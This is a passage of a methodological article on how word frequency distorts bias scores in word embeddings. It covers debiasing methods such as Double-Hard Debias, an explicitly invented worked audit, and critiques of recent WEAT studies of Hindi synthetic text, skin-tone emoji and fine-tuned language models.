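Second-order association also helps when data are sparse, because an embedding can learn about a rare word from its synonyms. On Wikipedia, *nurture* had a significant PMI-based score but the rarer *nourish* did not, so *nourish* may be neutral or just too rare to tell. The researchers recommend adding synonyms and other forms of the scored word.

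Auditors may lose little in practice by using the PMI-based score instead of embeddings. It did about as well overall in three comparisons with outside data, each made in two corpora. The largest gap was for occupations in the subtitles, where the correlation with women's share of the jobs was 0.66 for PMI, 0.67 for GloVe and 0.79 for SGNS.

### Changing the formula or the vectors

RIPA works on finished vectors and avoids the problem of unequal vector lengths, but it does not remove the direction that SGNS vectors share even in shuffled text. If *he* extends further along that direction than *she*, RIPA will still shift scores towards *he*, especially for words that also extend far along it. This is an inference, and scoring the shuffled Wikipedia vectors with RIPA would test it.

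Another approach removes the directions that encode frequency. Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, found that word vectors have a large component in common. In skip-gram vectors trained on Wikipedia, the average of all the vectors had a length of 1.25, compared with a typical vector length of 2.32. After they subtracted this average, μ, most of the remaining variation lay in a few directions, and a word's position along the top two was visibly related to its frequency. Their remedy is

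$$u'_w=u_w-\mu-\sum_{i=1}^{D}(e_i\cdot u_w)\,e_i,$$

where $e_1$ to $e_D$ are the directions with the most variation. They suggest removing about one direction per hundred dimensions.

Subtracting the average vector alone would not be enough. If rare words contain less of the common component, as they seem to in SGNS, subtracting the same vector from every word overcorrects the rare ones.

The processed vectors agreed slightly better with human ratings of word similarity, by 2.3% on average, so the removal did little harm to meaning overall. But Karkada and colleagues found that strong directions in word2vec can also represent topics, and topics such as sport or cooking may carry the associations an auditor is looking for. Before removing a direction, an auditor should check that it tracks frequency and does not also separate the group words.

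Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020) built on this idea in *Double-Hard Debias*. They first showed that frequency affects the gender direction in GloVe by duplicating every sentence containing *boy* and retraining the vectors. The length of the *boy*–*girl* offset changed by 5.8% and that of *man*–*woman* by 1.8%. They did not report retraining on the unchanged text, so some of this could be ordinary variation between training runs.

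Their method removes one direction before removing gender. They try each candidate and keep the one whose removal makes male-leaning and female-leaning words hardest to separate afterwards, rather than choosing by correlation with frequency. The chosen direction was the second strongest in GloVe and the eighth in word2vec. It may represent frequency, but choosing it this way would also favour a direction that carries gender.

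### Trying other group words

None of these controls protects against an unlucky choice of group words. When Zhang and colleagues compared ten gender pairs, switching from one pair to another changed a profession's score by at least one standard deviation in 66% of cases for RIPA and 69% for the cosine score.

Small changes in spelling also changed the labels. Labels from *gal* and *guy* agreed with those from *Gal* and *Guy* barely more than chance (0.03 on the scale where 0 is chance). With *she* and *he*, the cosine score labelled *surgeon* male and *surgeons* female. Capitalised and plural forms differ in frequency from the original words, but they also appear in different sentences, so these results do not isolate a frequency effect.

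Zhang and colleagues also scored words whose gender is known, such as *hen*, *rooster* and *lioness*. The scores agreed moderately at best with the correct gender. Any audit can include a few such words with little extra work, and if a score gets them wrong, there is little reason to trust it on words like *surgeon*.

### An invented audit

The numbers in this example are invented. A corpus has ten million words, and the window is five words on each side. Female words occur 40,000 times and male words 120,000 times. The audit's first finding, which doesn't require an embedding, is that a quarter of the gendered mentions are female.

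The auditor then counts how often five scored words appear near each group and trains SGNS on the real text and on 39 shuffled versions. A positive score means that a word leans towards women.

| Scored word | Near female words | Near male words | PMI-based score (95% interval) | Cosine score | Range in shuffled text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *nurse* | 240 | 200 | 1.28 (1.09 to 1.47) | 0.12 | −0.05 to −0.02 |
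| *clerk* | 60 | 180 | 0.00 (−0.29 to 0.29) | −0.04 | −0.05 to −0.02 |
| *surgeon* | 30 | 150 | −0.51 (−0.90 to −0.12) | −0.07 | −0.05 to −0.01 |
| *embroidery* | 45 | 120 | 0.12 (−0.22 to 0.46) | 0.08 | −0.04 to 0.00 |
| *farrier* | 1 | 9 | −1.10 (−3.16 to 0.97) | −0.05 | −0.07 to 0.03 |

*Nurse* accounts for 240 of the female words' 400,000 neighbours and 200 of the male words' 1,200,000, so its score is log[(240/400,000)/(200/1,200,000)] = log 3.6 = 1.28. The standard error is √(1/240 + 1/200) = 0.096.

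*Nurse* leans female on both measures. *Clerk* appears three times as often near male words, but so would any neutral word in this corpus, and its male cosine score is no larger than frequency alone would produce. An auditor who looked only at cosines would have called *clerk* biased.

*Surgeon* leans male on both measures, and with a p-value of 0.011 the result remains significant after correction for five tests. *Embroidery* has no clear first-order association, but its female cosine score is well outside the shuffled range. It may share neighbours with female words, and the auditor should check which ones. *Farrier* has the most extreme male PMI-based score in the table, but its counts are far too low to support any conclusion.

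Next, the auditor repeats the calculation for *surgeon* with different group words. With pronouns alone, *surgeon* appears 24 times near 34,000 female words and 144 times near 112,000 male ones, for a score of −0.60 (−1.03 to −0.17). With nouns such as *woman* and *man*, it appears six times near each group, for a score of 0.29 (−0.84 to 1.42). The noun result neither confirms nor contradicts the pronoun result, so the auditor should report the finding as one about pronouns.

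### What dissonance can certify

Dissonance, Williams and Heidenreich's measure of how far two frequency ratios differ, does not account for which words occur together, so no value of it can show that a dataset is free of stereotypes. It also cannot show that the frequencies are balanced. Suppose that in the invented corpus *he* is three times as frequent as *she*, *surgeon* occurs 1,200 times, *nurse* 2,000 times and the most common word 600,000 times. The dissonance between *he*–*she* and *surgeon*–*nurse* is then 0.12, although neither pair is balanced.

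If *surgeon* were three times as frequent as *nurse*, the two ratios would match and dissonance would be zero, but *he* would still be three times as frequent as *she*. The frequency ratio of the group words is therefore more useful than dissonance for judging how likely it is that frequency might affect a bias score.

Dissonance can still serve as a rough check on content, as with the British cities and counties. A change in dissonance between two samples of similar size can be a reason to look at what the text is about.

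### Association tests in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use WEAT and related tests, now often on text or models that language models helped to create. Three recent papers that use these tests report no control for frequency in their main text.

In *BhashaKritika*, Manoj, Rachamalla and colleagues (2025) generated 540 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of synthetic text in ten Indian languages. To check the Hindi text for bias, they trained FastText vectors and ran WEATs on gender, caste, race, religion and region. Effect sizes reached 1.73 for religion in how-to articles and 1.58 for gender in stories.

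For textbook-style Hindi, the religion effect was 1.43 in the source web pages and 1.14 in the synthetic text. The researchers interpret this drop as a reduction in bias. If the generating models also changed how often Hindu and Muslim terms occur, frequency could account for some of the drop, because FastText scores shift when group words become rarer. A table of the counts of these terms in both texts would show whether this is a concern.

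They also replaced about 20 stereotyped passages per term with passages that reverse the stereotype, and the effect size fell from 1.34 to 1.29. This drop of 0.05 is small compared with the spread in starting effect sizes across the paper's three analyses of synthetic textbook-style Hindi, which were 1.30, 1.34 and 1.14. Retraining on several random samples would show whether the drop is more than noise.

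In *Digital Skin, Digital Bias*, Li, Meka and colleagues (2026) tested emoji with different skin tones in the embedding emoji2vec and four language models. For each of up to 82 roles, such as professions, they compared two tones by their closeness to five "good" and five "bad" emoji. The average WEAT effect size for light against dark was 1.66 in Qwen, 1.22 in Llama and −1.46 in Mistral.

These numbers almost certainly reflect how many roles differ in each direction, not how large the differences are. With one emoji on each side, the effect size can only be 2 or −2, as Ethayarajh and colleagues proved, and a mix of those two values can produce all 75 averages in the table. The 1.66 then means that the light tone scored closer to the good emoji in 75 of 82 roles, and the −1.46 means that it did so in 11. The direction is consistent across roles, but the differences could be tiny.

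Frequency can affect these models in different ways. Emoji2vec builds each vector from the words in the emoji's official description, so how often people use an emoji has no direct effect, though the frequencies of words such as *dark* and *light* might. Mistral splits the dark skin-tone modifier into five tokens and every other tone into two. BERT splits rare names in a similar way, and this splitting could affect a vector regardless of what the model has learned about people with dark skin. Comparing roles whose toned versions are about equally common would be a first step towards separating these effects.

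Jeliński, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States*, measured how further training changes a language model's associations. They recorded the model's internal vectors for sentences about social groups and for positive and negative sentences. They described each vector by its similarity to 1,000 fixed reference sentences, then compared the resulting associations with those of the original model.

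Using the same sentences in both models partly controls for frequency, because any frequency effect that further training leaves unchanged will cancel in the comparison. But the new training data can mention some groups more than others, and the method can't distinguish this from a change in how those groups are described.

Of the three papers, only this one checks the internal measure against what the models write. Changes in the two were significantly correlated in 15 of 18 settings. The correlation was as strong as −0.84 for Llama on a test of agreement with stereotypes (negative because a lower score means more bias) and nearly absent for Gemma in one setting (−0.04).

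### Debiasing, and bias in use

If part of a bias score comes from frequency, a debiasing method can lower the score without changing any stereotype. Removing the frequency effect can also raise a score. In the invented audit, frequency pushes *nurse* towards men, so removing that effect would make its female score larger. An auditor evaluating a debiasing method therefore needs a measure other than the score the method was designed to reduce.

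Wang and colleagues report several such measures. They started from Hard Debias, a method by Bolukbasi and colleagues that removes the gender direction from the vectors of neutral words. The "Clustering" column shows how accurately an algorithm can still sort the 500 most male and 500 most female words into two groups by gender, where 50% is chance. The last column is for a program that works out whom a pronoun refers to. It shows the difference, in points, between the program's accuracy score on sentences that fit a stereotype (a physician called *he*) and its score on sentences that do not, for one of two sentence types.

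| GloVe vectors | WEAT, career and family | Clustering | Pronoun gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.81 | 100% | 29.0 |
| Hard Debias | 1.55 | 62.1% | 19.7 |
| Double-Hard Debias | 1.53 | 55.5% | 7.7 |

Removing the extra direction cut the pronoun gap by more than half but hardly changed the WEAT result, which remained highly significant. Someone using only WEAT would have concluded that the extra step achieved nothing. The clustering result is not fully independent evidence, because Wang and colleagues used the same kind of clustering to choose the direction.

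An embedding can still do harm when its measured bias is an artefact of word frequency. If *clerk* scores as male although the text does not associate clerks with men, the score is misleading about the text, but the vector for *clerk* is still closer to the male words. A program that ranks job applications by cosine similarity would use that vector, and it could favour men for clerical jobs whether the cause was a stereotype or word frequency.

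The opposite inference is just as unsafe. Jeliński and colleagues review the research on whether bias scores inside a model predict its behaviour and call the evidence inconclusive. The strongest negative results come from static word embeddings. They also warn that someone could train a model to keep its internal score low without making its answers less biased. To find out whether a system treats groups differently, an auditor has to test its behaviour, for example by giving it job applications that differ only in the name.
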